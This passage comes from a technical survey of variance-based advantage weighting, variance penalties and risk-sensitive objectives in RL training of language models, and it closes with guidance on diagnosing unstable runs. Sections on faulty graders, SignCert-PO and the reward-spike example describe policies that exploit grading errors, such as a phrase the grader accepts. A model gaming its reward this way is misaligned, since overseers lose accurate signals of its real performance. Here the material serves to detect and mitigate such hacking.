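and gives each rollout the advantage

A = d · [ (1 − w) · A_out + w · A_mix ]

where A_out and A_mix are ordinary GRPO advantages from the two rewards, and d is larger for prompts of medium difficulty. If σ_out is 0.4 and σ_mix is 0.5, the mixed advantage gets a weight of 0.56. If the outcome rewards vary less, so that σ_out is 0.1 and σ_mix 0.32, the weight rises to 0.76.

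The method treats high variance as informative only up to a cap. If w reaches the cap, or if the group already has the highest possible outcome reward, the method sets w to zero and ignores the judge. The cap is meant to exclude erratic scores, but when all the outcome rewards in a group are equal, σ_out is zero and w is almost exactly 1. Any cap below 1 therefore also excludes the judge from these groups, where the outcome reward gives no signal. A cap above 1 never applies.

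At the batch level, AWPO narrows the clipping range as the batch's average reliance on the mixed reward increases, so token probabilities can change less before clipping stops them. As with ordinary clipping, this has no effect on the first step after sampling.

On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
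|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.6 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 15.5 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 15.3 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| AWPO, mixed reward without the gate | 15.5 | 48.1 | 38.1 |
| AWPO, fixed clipping range | 15.9 | 47.3 | 39.6 |
| AWPO | 18.6 | 52.1 | 40.5 |

Lin and colleagues highlight a gain of 10.5 points over GRPO for the 4B model. More than half of that gain comes from GRPO making the model worse, and the gain over the untrained model is 4.1 points. Removing the gate or the adaptive clipping lowered accuracy at every model size, which is evidence for the method. However, all the comparisons for a given model use the same AWPO run, so one lucky run would make every component look useful. With 800 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone.

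Their theory gives weaker support. It starts from the same assumption about curvature as the SNR rule, but it derives an upper limit on the improvement from one step:

improvement ≤ a·ρ²·V_A + b·V_A

Here V_A is the variance of the advantages, ρ measures how well they align with directions in which the policy can change, and a and b are positive constants. The second term comes from noise and raises the limit on improvement, so a judge that assigns scores at random could raise that limit. In the guarantee behind the SNR rule, by contrast, the noise term is negative. Raising the limit does not make improvement more likely, so support for AWPO has to come from its experiments.

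### Shrinking negative advantages

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, damp only part of the update. Hysteretic Policy Optimization keeps positive advantages as they are and multiplies negative ones by a factor α between 0 and 1. It uses centred rewards without division by the standard deviation. In the variance-aware version, the factor depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

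α = α₀ · (1 − exp(−α₁ / δ²)), where δ = 0.5 − std

The constants are α₀ = 0.4 and α₁ = 0.01, and 0.5 is the highest standard deviation that right-or-wrong rewards can have. A tiny constant added to δ² prevents division by zero. Sana and colleagues read low variance as confidence in the group's rewards and high variance as uncertainty. They almost remove the negative advantages when variance is low and give them more weight when it is high.

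This changes the balance between prompts as well. In a group with a share q of correct answers, a correct answer gets 1 − q and a wrong one −αq, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − (1 − α)q. For groups of eight:

| Correct answers | Factor on negative advantages | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.12 | 23% |

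The method mostly reduces the influence of prompts that the policy already answers well. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct and the grader rejects one, the factor cuts that answer's advantage from −0.88 to −0.10. A single false positive among eight wrong answers keeps its full advantage of +0.88. The variance-aware version therefore suits a grader that produces false negatives, although Sana and colleagues did not design it for grading errors.

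They compared the variance-aware factor with GRPO on TeleLogs, a task of diagnosing faults in mobile networks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It did better than GRPO with 1 and with 16 prompts per batch, but they show this only as curves and prefer another version, A-HPO. A-HPO sets α for the whole batch to the number of positive advantages divided by the number of negative ones, kept between 0.4 and 1. It reached a reward of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GRPO. A fixed α of 0.6 reached 0.83, and a fixed α of 0.4 reached 0.76. The variance-aware factor never exceeds 0.4, so it stays in a range where fixed factors did worse.

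Within each group, the negative advantages have exactly the same total magnitude as the positive ones. This undercuts the argument for A-HPO, which is that wrong answers dominate the update early in training because they outnumber correct ones. That argument is based on the number of negative advantages and leaves out their size. The benefit on TeleLogs may be real, but it probably has another cause, such as the greater weight on hard prompts.

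### Enlarging the groups that remain

Zero-variance groups dilute a batch's average gradient. Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, a report on a system for web research, compensate for this with RAPO (Reward-Aware Policy Optimization). It multiplies the advantages in groups with some reward variance by

number of groups in the batch / number of groups with reward variance

If 8 of 32 groups have reward variance, their advantages become four times as large. This produces the same update as averaging over those 8 groups alone and, unlike DAPO, doesn't require generating replacement groups.

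RAPO treats any reward variance as informative, so it can magnify an update based entirely on errors. The training batches had 32 prompts with 5 rollouts each. If the policy solved none of the prompts and the grader passed 5% of wrong answers, about 7 groups would contain a false positive, and RAPO would multiply their advantages by about 4.4. The reward also includes a small format term, so a group in which every answer is wrong and one is badly formatted counts as informative too.

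A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four search benchmarks when trained with RAPO instead of GRPO. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on SimpleQA to 5.4 points on Seal0, or 6 of 111 questions. RAPO also drops prompts that the policy solves at least 90% of the time, and it inserts an earlier successful answer into groups where every rollout failed. Singh and colleagues did not test the rescaling separately, so its contribution is unknown.

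### Opposite responses to the same batch

Suppose all 32 groups in one batch have reward variance, but only 16 do in another. The ordinary average makes the second update half as large as the first. The second batch's SNR is also about half as high, because halving the share of informative rollouts divides the squared signal by four but the variance only by two. Before clamping, the SNR rule would therefore also halve the learning rate, making the second update a quarter as large as the first. RAPO would double the advantages, making the two updates the same size.

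The disagreement is about curvature. Huang and colleagues assume one limit on curvature for the whole of training, so the step should always be shorter when the signal is weaker. Ge and colleagues, in their defence of GRPO's divisor, showed that the limit falls along with a prompt's reward variance. Curvature is therefore low whether informative groups are rare because the policy has mastered most prompts or because most prompts are too hard. Longer steps may be safe in the first case. In the second, which is common early in training, RAPO is riskiest because grading errors make up a larger share of the rewards that vary.

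AWPO and variance-aware HPO also handle the variance within a group differently. AWPO gives the judge more influence when including its scores raises the variance, whereas HPO treats high variance as uncertainty. Neither method measures how much of the variance is noise, and all of it can be noise, as with the coin-toss grader.

### What Adam and gradient clipping undo

The optimiser can cancel a scale factor that an algorithm applies to the gradient. Adam divides gradients by a running average of their recent size, so it gradually cancels a factor that persists across many batches, but a factor applied to only one batch mostly remains because a single batch barely changes the average.

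How quickly Adam cancels a lasting change depends on how many past steps its running average of squared gradients covers. Singh and colleagues used about 20 steps, compared with the usual 1,000 or so. If RAPO began to double all advantages and nothing else changed, steps would be about 10% longer after 20 updates and 2% longer after 60. With the usual setting, they would still be about 84% longer after 60 updates. In their runs, RAPO's factor therefore changed the step size mainly when the number of informative groups varied over the short term.

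Adam also does part of the SNR rule's work by itself. *Two Clocks* models Adam as dividing each gradient by its typical length, √(‖g‖² + V). The average movement along the true gradient is then

η · ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + V) = η · √( N·SNR / (1 + N·SNR) )

if V is the single-rollout variance divided by N. This is the square root of the factor that Huang and colleagues derive, so noisier training already produces less movement in the useful direction. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without momentum, which leaves their factor intact but says little about the benefit of adding it to Adam. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes, likewise warns that AdamW, off-policy updates and averaging over tokens weaken the link between gradient noise and progress in language models.

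One way to keep a factor intact is to apply it to the learning rate, after Adam has done its division. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, do this for systems that train on rollouts from older versions of the policy. Each rollout gets a weight w, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

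If 60 rollouts have a weight of 1 and four have a weight of 8, the effective sample size is about 27, meaning the 64 rollouts are worth about 27 equally weighted ones. The method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of effective to actual sample size, adjusted for the ratio seen in ordinary training. In this example, the square root is about 0.65 before the adjustment. In a task with tool use, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105, although it also changed the baseline. The effective sample size detects outdated rollouts but not grading errors.

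The square root comes from a common rule for Adam that scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used this rule for GRPO and found that learning per rollout stayed roughly constant until batches reached 2,048 prompts. The rule worked less well in *Two Clocks*, with eight gradient steps per batch. Reaching the same accuracy took 1.4 to 2.3 times as many rollouts with batches of 4,096 rollouts as with batches of 512.

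Gradient-norm clipping can cancel a factor applied to the advantages, even within one batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, often 1, to that limit. If a batch's gradient has a length of 3, halving the advantages reduces it to 1.5, but clipping brings it to 1 with or without the halving. If the length is 0.5, multiplying the advantages by 4 raises it to 2, and clipping then cuts it to 1, so only a factor of 2 remains. Clipping doesn't change a factor on the learning rate, which is applied afterward. The SNR rule scales the learning rate in this way and uses a clipping limit of 1.

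### Noise in the scale itself

A scale factor computed from one batch is affected by that batch's sampling noise. In the RAPO example, if each group has a 25% chance of being informative, the expected number among 32 is 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The multiplier would then often vary between 3 and 6 even if the policy did not change. A-HPO has a similar problem with small batches. With a single prompt and eight rollouts, its factor is 0.4 when two answers are correct, 0.6 when three are and 1 when four are. Sana and colleagues suggest smoothing the factor over time or holding it constant when batches are very small.

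The SNR is harder to estimate, because the signal is the small amount left after subtracting a much larger noise term. With 256 rollouts and a 1/SNR of 14,300, the signal makes up only 1.8% of the squared length of the average gradient. If the noise were spread evenly over 1,000 independent directions, that squared length would vary by about 4.5% from batch to batch by chance, and the estimated signal would be negative on at least a third of steps. The chance variation would be smaller than the signal only if the noise were spread over more than 6,000 directions.

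The effects of these errors also do not average out across batches. A batch whose gradient is unusually long by chance produces a high estimate of the signal, so the rule can give that batch a larger learning rate than its neighbours. Using the SNR from earlier batches prevents a batch's own noise from raising its learning rate. A running average that gives each new batch a weight of 10% would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 23% of its one-batch value, but it would take several updates to respond to a sudden grading fault.

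## When penalising variance helps and when it hurts

The SNR rule and AWPO use variance to decide how much to trust an update or a judge. An algorithm can also treat low variance as a goal in itself, accepting a lower average reward in exchange for a more consistent one. But with right-or-wrong rewards, variance is zero whether a policy always fails or always succeeds.

### Subtracting variance from the mean reward

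Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The simplest rule of this kind maximises

p − λ·p(1 − p)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to p is

1 − λ(1 − 2p)

Training raises the success rate where this derivative is positive and lowers it where it is negative. With λ = 2, the derivative is 4p − 1, so training lowers the success rate on every prompt that the policy solves less than 25% of the time. The derivative changes sign at p = (λ − 1)/(2λ), which is 0 for λ = 1 and approaches 50% as λ grows. A penalty with λ < 1 never reverses the update, but it still moves weight from hard prompts to easy ones. With λ = 0.5, the derivative is 0.6 at 10% success and 1.4 at 90%.

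Subtracting the measured variance from every reward would have no effect, because the baseline cancels it. To follow the derivative above, the algorithm has to replace each reward r with r − λ(r − μ)², where μ is the group mean. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, μ is 0.125. With λ = 2, the correct answer then scores 1 − 2 × 0.875², or −0.53, which is lower than the −0.03 that each wrong answer scores.

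Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because it enlarges the reversed advantage to full size:

| Correct answers out of eight | Score of a correct answer minus score of a wrong one | GRPO advantage of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +1.00 |
| 7 | +2.5 | +0.38 |

The reversal can also affect prompts with solve rates well above the 25% turning point. If the policy solves a prompt 40% of the time, 9% of its groups of eight contain exactly one correct answer, and the update makes that answer less likely.

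A penalty on the variance of the whole batch can reverse the update for every prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the batch mean is m, the variance is m(1 − m), and the penalty multiplies every prompt's update by the same factor, 1 − λ(1 − 2m). For λ = 2 and m = 0.2, the factor is −0.2, so the update trains the policy to lower its success rate. The risk is greatest early in training, when success rates are low.

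### Dividing the mean by the standard deviation

Another possible rule multiplies each batch's update by the batch's mean reward divided by its standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, this weight is √(m/(1 − m)):

| Mean reward of the batch | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 |

A batch of easy prompts with a mean of 0.8 gets four times the weight of a batch of hard prompts with a mean of 0.2. Some of the variation in weight is due to chance. In the earlier example with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts each, the batch mean varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. A batch one standard deviation above 0.5 would get 18% more weight than one the same distance below, even though the policy had not changed.

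The rule can reduce the effect of some grading faults but amplify others. In the earlier example, a fault made the grader reject a fifth of correct answers, and the average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.79. The weight would drop from 9.9 to 1.9, cutting the faulty batch's influence to about a fifth. But if a fault made the grader accept nearly everything, so that a batch of hard prompts scored 0.99 instead of 0.2, the weight would rise from 0.5 to 9.9.

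The weight also depends on the arbitrary choice of reward values. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, a batch with 20% success has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its weight is −0.75, which reverses the whole update.

The experiments below measure other kinds of variance, such as disagreement between reward models, so none of them tests either of these rules.

### Disagreement between reward models

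Penalising variance makes more sense when the variance measures how much several graders disagree about the same answer. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward heads on top of one shared language model, all with the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. The heads' scores for a single answer still had an average variance of more than 4.

Banerjee and Gopalan then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with PPO. They made the KL penalty stronger for answers on which the heads disagreed, so the policy moved less towards answers with uncertain scores. In their theory, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

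π₀(y | x) · exp( r / (β·σ²) )

where π₀ is the starting policy, r the estimated reward, σ² its variance and β the strength of the penalty. They liken r/σ² to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an investment's return with its risk. (The exact solution also subtracts a constant from r, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Without that constant, adding ten points to every reward would change the policy.)

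They trained 40 policies with each method and had a larger reward model judge them. The untrained model scored 0.19.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| PPO with the disagreement penalty | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The penalty made the results steadier but reduced the improvement by 80%. It also fails by the paper's own criterion, the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy. If the scores are normally distributed, the penalty raised that risk from 27% to 39%. It probably made the worst outcomes milder, since the bottom 5% of policies would score below 0.04 with the penalty and below −0.06 without it. The answers were at most ten tokens long, so the experiment is a poor guide to training on long reasoning.

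Their simulations suggest that such a penalty is most useful when the error variance differs widely across answers. When it ranged from 3 to 100, the penalty cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the mean. When it ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.12. The penalty steers the policy towards answers with more reliable scores, so it can do little when all the scores are about equally uncertain.

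### Uneven scores on several criteria

Variance can also measure how unevenly an answer meets several criteria. A medical answer may be clearly written but leave out an urgent warning, and an average lets the good writing make up for the omission. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardises the scores for each criterion within the group and then averages them. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average with a soft minimum:

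A = −(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ_j exp(−k·Z_j) )

Here Z_j is the answer's standardised score on criterion j, and M is the number of criteria. For small k, the expression is close to the mean score minus k/2 times the variance of the scores. As k grows, it approaches the lowest score.

Montero and colleagues also tested a direct penalty, the mean minus β times the variance. Suppose an answer scores +1 on one criterion and −1 on another, and a better version raises the first score to +3:

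| Rule | Scores of +1 and −1 | Scores of +3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | +1 |
| Mean minus variance (β = 1) | −1 | −3 |
| Soft minimum (k = 1) | −0.43 | −0.33 |

The direct penalty lowers the advantage of an answer that improves on one criterion and gets worse on none. The same flaw makes the penalty on success rates lower the success rate on hard prompts. The soft minimum avoids this flaw because raising any score always raises the result.

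They trained three sizes of model on medical questions, with 5 to 17 criteria per question and a language model as judge. The table shows average scores over five runs on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical test questions, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

| Method | 3B: best / final | 7B: best / final | 14B: best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with one overall score | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
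| GDPO (average) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

Every method lost performance late in training, but the soft minimum lost much less than the average did. The direct penalty did about as well as the soft minimum at 7 billion parameters but collapsed at 3 billion. The soft minimum's advantage over a single overall score is less certain, since its lead at the best checkpoint is 0.012 at 14 billion parameters, which could be due to chance.

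Montero and colleagues chose k by its effect on the final HealthBench scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the other two sizes are a fairer test. The scores depended heavily on k. In single runs, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. On a tool-calling task with only two criteria, the soft minimum sped up learning of the required format, but final accuracy was about the same as with GDPO.

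This method can give extra weight to a criterion that is judged unreliably, because random verdicts often produce an answer's lowest score. When Montero and colleagues replaced the verdicts on one criterion with coin tosses, its weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share with the soft minimum and 2.10 times with a plain minimum. HealthBench scores hardly changed, but the test covered only one bad criterion and errors that the policy could not exploit.

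*DVAO* (2026) also combines several objectives, but gives the most weight to those whose scores vary most within the group. An objective on which all answers score the same cannot help to rank them. This is compatible with RVPO, which looks at how one answer's scores vary across objectives, while *DVAO* looks at how different answers' scores vary on one objective. Like AWPO, however, *DVAO* can give more weight to a judge whose scores are mostly noise.

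### Training on prompts with high variance

Penalising variance within a prompt works against methods that seek out high-variance prompts because the policy has most to learn from them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VCRL*, keep a prompt only if its group reward variance reaches a set share of the maximum. The share is 30% for the first 20 steps and 80% after that. With groups of 16, the first limit admits prompts with 2 to 14 correct answers, and the second admits those with 5 to 11. A memory bank of earlier high-variance prompts fills the gaps in the batch. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

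| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with selection by variance | 44.7 | 52.7 |
| GRPO with selection and memory bank | 49.4 | 57.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the memory bank, since selection alone accounts for only 3.0 of the 7.7 points gained by the smaller model and 2.4 of the 7.5 gained by the larger one.

The 80% limit also filters out most scattered grading errors. Suppose the policy cannot solve a prompt and the grader passes 5% of wrong answers. Plain GRPO would train on 56% of that prompt's groups, while VCRL would admit only about one in a thousand. But VCRL would admit 55% of the groups if the grader passed 30% of wrong answers, and 92% if it passed half of them at random. The limit also excludes most early successes. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, VCRL would admit less than 2% of that prompt's groups.

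In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a milder version for models that reason about images. They draw half of each batch at random and the other half according to a score that combines reward variance with the diversity of the answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 51.8 with GRPO. In lower-compute runs with other settings, the averages ranged from 50.9 to 52.3, so the gain is about as large as the differences between settings.

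Leng and colleagues also prove that the expected improvement from one step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. They assume that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of that variance, which is already most of the conclusion. The assumption fails if the grader tosses a coin, because the reward variance is 0.25 but the expected gradient is zero. It also fails with a perfect grader for the one-parameter policy described earlier. That policy's gradient equals the variance, so the squared gradient shrinks much faster than the variance on very easy or very hard prompts.

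### Risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, go further and reward variance directly. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, maximises

(1/β) · ln E[ e^(β·r) ]

For small β, this is close to the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore seeks risk and a negative β avoids it. Unlike the direct penalty, this objective always increases with the success rate, so it never trains the policy to fail. The table shows how strongly each objective raises the success rate on a prompt, where 1 is the effect of maximising the mean:

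| Success rate | Mean minus 2 × variance | Risk-averse (β = −2) | Risk-seeking (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.60 | 0.47 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 2.60 | 1.95 | 0.47 |

Seeking risk helps when the policy is stuck on a mediocre solution. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the policy started out favouring an action worth 0.6 and almost never tried the best one, worth 1. Maximising the mean left it at 0.6, but with β of 4 or more it found the best action. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average chance of success in one attempt and in 32 attempts, in percent, was:

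| Model | GRPO: 1 / 32 attempts | RS-GRPO: 1 / 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gains are larger with 32 attempts because RS-GRPO solves more of the problems that GRPO never solves. However, RS-GRPO is somewhat less reliable on easy problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 3% of problems went from always solved to usually solved, while 1% went from usually solved to always solved.

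These tests used exact answer checkers, and RS-GRPO is more exposed to false positives than Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the divisor. At β = 2, a lone passing answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +1.55 under RS-GRPO and +0.88 under Dr. GRPO, whether or not it is correct. RS-GRPO's advantages are the same as those of SoftmaxGRPO with a temperature of 1/β, apart from a constant factor.

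*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as risk-averse, yet the method also favours hard questions. Avoiding risk across many questions means improving the lowest scores, whereas seeking risk among the answers to one question means giving more weight to a rare success. RiskPO adds up the rewards for each bundle of five questions, gives extra weight to bundles in the lowest 20% of scores, and ignores improvements above the 80th percentile.

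With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO and 40.4% for GRPO. About 60% of its lead over DAPO comes from three extra problems on two editions of the AIME. When Ren and colleagues reversed the objective to favour high-scoring bundles, the policy's answers quickly became less varied and its accuracy on MATH stalled at about 54%, while the policy trained with the original objective reached 56%.

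Bundling appears to matter at least as much as the attitude to risk. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five but 65.8% without bundling, below GRPO's 66.6%. Ren and colleagues argue that bundling also provides a signal when the policy fails every attempt at a question. But if all answers to all five questions are wrong, every bundle gets the same negative advantage, which on average has no effect on the policy, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none.

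### High, steady scores from a faulty grader

A policy that exploits a consistent grading error can earn rewards that are both high and steady. Suppose one policy honestly solves 80% of its prompts. Another has learned a phrase that the grader almost always accepts, and passes 98% of the time whatever its real accuracy. The rules from the start of this section rate them as follows:

| Rule | Honest policy | Policy that uses the phrase |
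|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Mean over standard deviation | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Selecting high-variance prompts does not prevent this either. On a prompt the policy cannot solve, the variance is highest when half the answers contain the phrase. A method such as VCRL would train on the prompt while the phrase is spreading and drop it once nearly every answer contains the phrase. By then the policy has learned to produce the phrase, and dropping the prompt does not undo that.

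Disagreement between reward models can reveal errors that only some of them make, but not errors they all share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that policies still exploit misleading features when all the reward models agree on them. The ten heads that Banerjee and Gopalan used are especially likely to share errors because they are attached to the same underlying model.

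Ono and colleagues measured reward hacking by training policies with a small reward model and evaluating them with a stronger one. With Dr. GRPO, the reward from the small model kept rising while the reward from the stronger model collapsed. The small model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

### Testing whether an advantage could change sign

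To reduce this problem, Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change before an answer's advantage switched from positive to negative or the reverse. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights w. The advantage of answer j, without division by the standard deviation, is therefore w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Changing w by a distance ε can change this advantage by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that could flip the sign is

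Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. For example, suppose two answers both have an advantage of +0.6 but are at distances of 2 and 6 from the group's average features. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first advantage shrinks to +0.3 and the second becomes −0.3, so the update makes the more unusual answer less likely. SignCert-PO chooses ε so that a fixed share of the advantages in each batch change sign (40% in one set of runs).

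The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the stronger model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written reference. UWO, a more cautious way of training with several reward models, lowers the reward where three of them disagree.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | UWO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
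| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, even when compared with two methods that the table leaves out. One of those two, BSPO, had a win rate of 78.3% on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. SignCert-PO's gains over Dr. GRPO were largest where the reward model was least reliable. UWO, which penalises disagreement between reward models, lowered the win rate in all four summary settings and raised it in both instruction settings. Its three reward models were smaller than the single one used by the other methods, which may partly explain its lower win rates on summaries.

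Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the stronger model's verdicts. A real project would need human labels or another trusted judge instead. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the reward assigned by the stronger model collapsed for both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

SignCert-PO offers little protection against a strong, consistent error in the reward model. Δ_j cannot exceed the length of w, and it reaches that maximum when an answer's features differ from the average exactly along the direction of w. A phrase that shifts the features in this direction would look as reliable as any real improvement in quality. The method also requires a reward model with a final layer of this kind, so it cannot be used with unit tests or answer checkers.

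## Diagnosing an unstable run and testing a remedy

The choice of prompts alone moves the average reward of a 64-prompt batch by about 0.04, so one odd batch is weak evidence of trouble. To find a cause, an engineer needs several measurements from the same step. Saving each batch's prompts, rollouts, grades and token probabilities, along with regular checkpoints, also helps because it lets the engineer replay a suspicious batch.

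### What to log

Two of the measurements need a fixed set of prompts held out of training. The training grader scores the policy's answers to these prompts, and a more reliable grader scores the same answers every 20 steps or so. The other measurements come from the training batches.

| Measurement | Prompt mix | Grading errors | Sampling noise | Optimisation fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward on fixed prompts | Steady while the batch average moves | Rises without a gain in trusted accuracy | Brief wobble | Lasting fall |
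| Group reward variance | Shifts when the data source changes | High on prompts the policy always solves or always fails | Varies around a steady level | Sinks as answers become identical |
| Share of zero-variance groups | Jumps with new data | Drops if errors are scattered, rises if the grader passes or fails everything | Varies around a steady level | Climbs steadily |
| Gradient norm | Shifts when the data source changes | Jumps in batches where the graders disagree | Falls when the batch grows | Grows from step to step or becomes infinite |
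| Clipped fraction | Little change | Little change | Little change | High from the start, or rising |
| KL from the starting model | Little change | Climbs while trusted accuracy falls | Little change | Jumps within a few steps |
| Accuracy under the trusted grader | Steady | Flat or falling while reward rises | Stays within its error bar | Falls together with reward |

No single row is enough to diagnose a run, as the failures that Verma documents show. A search agent's reward held steady at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Only a separate accuracy measurement revealed the problem.

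Entropy per token, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, is also worth logging. In another run, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. The spread of rewards within groups dropped to zero, the KL divergence jumped, and the answers became identical. Verma attributes the collapse to the clipping rule, which limited how much the probability of good tokens could increase.

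The clipped fraction is the most specific sign of an optimisation fault, because prompts and grades do not affect probability ratios at the first step after sampling. The ratios should all be 1 at that point, but the software that generates rollouts may calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. When Verma generated rollouts with weights compressed to 4 bits, 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2.

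Some apparent failures are measurement errors. If training and evaluation format their prompts differently, reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, as in reward hacking. Badly formatted answers that are common in evaluation but absent in training indicate a prompt mismatch.

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5. These limits come from one practitioner's runs, so they are only starting points. The proposed rule for stopping a run is more useful. It stops the run at once if values become infinite, ratios explode or format errors surge. If entropy is low, it stops the run only when the reward spread has also collapsed and held-out accuracy is not improving, since entropy also falls when a policy learns normally. A flat reward is no reason to stop early, because in these runs the reward lagged behind real improvement by 50 to 100 steps.

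### Working through a reward spike

Suppose a run with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts each has averaged a reward of 0.50, and one batch averages 0.68. That is 4.4 standard deviations above the run's average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Re-grading comes first because it needs no new rollouts. The training grader grades 510 of the 512 answers the same as before, so erratic grading is not the cause. A trusted grader passes 282 answers, compared with the training grader's 348, for an average of 0.55. On neighbouring batches, the trusted grader averages 0.49, which is 0.01 below the training grader. Grading errors therefore explain about 0.12 of the jump. The remaining 0.06 is 1.5 standard deviations, which is ordinary variation.

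The engineer then loads the checkpoint from before the update and generates new answers to the same 64 prompts. With the prompts fixed, chance moves the average by only about 0.018. The new answers score 0.67 with the training grader and 0.54 with the trusted one. Lucky sampling would not have repeated itself, so the fault is tied to the prompts. Other causes would have given other results:

| Cause of the spike | Same grader, same answers | Trusted grader, same answers | New answers to the same prompts |
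|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | High | High | High with both graders |
| Lucky sampling | High | High | Normal with both graders |
| Erratic grading | Normal | Normal | Normal with both graders |
| Repeatable grading fault | High | Normal | High with the training grader only |

Reading the disputed answers shows that almost all of them belong to 12 prompts from a newly added source whose reference answers are single digits. The disputes arise because the checker accepts any final line that contains the reference digit.

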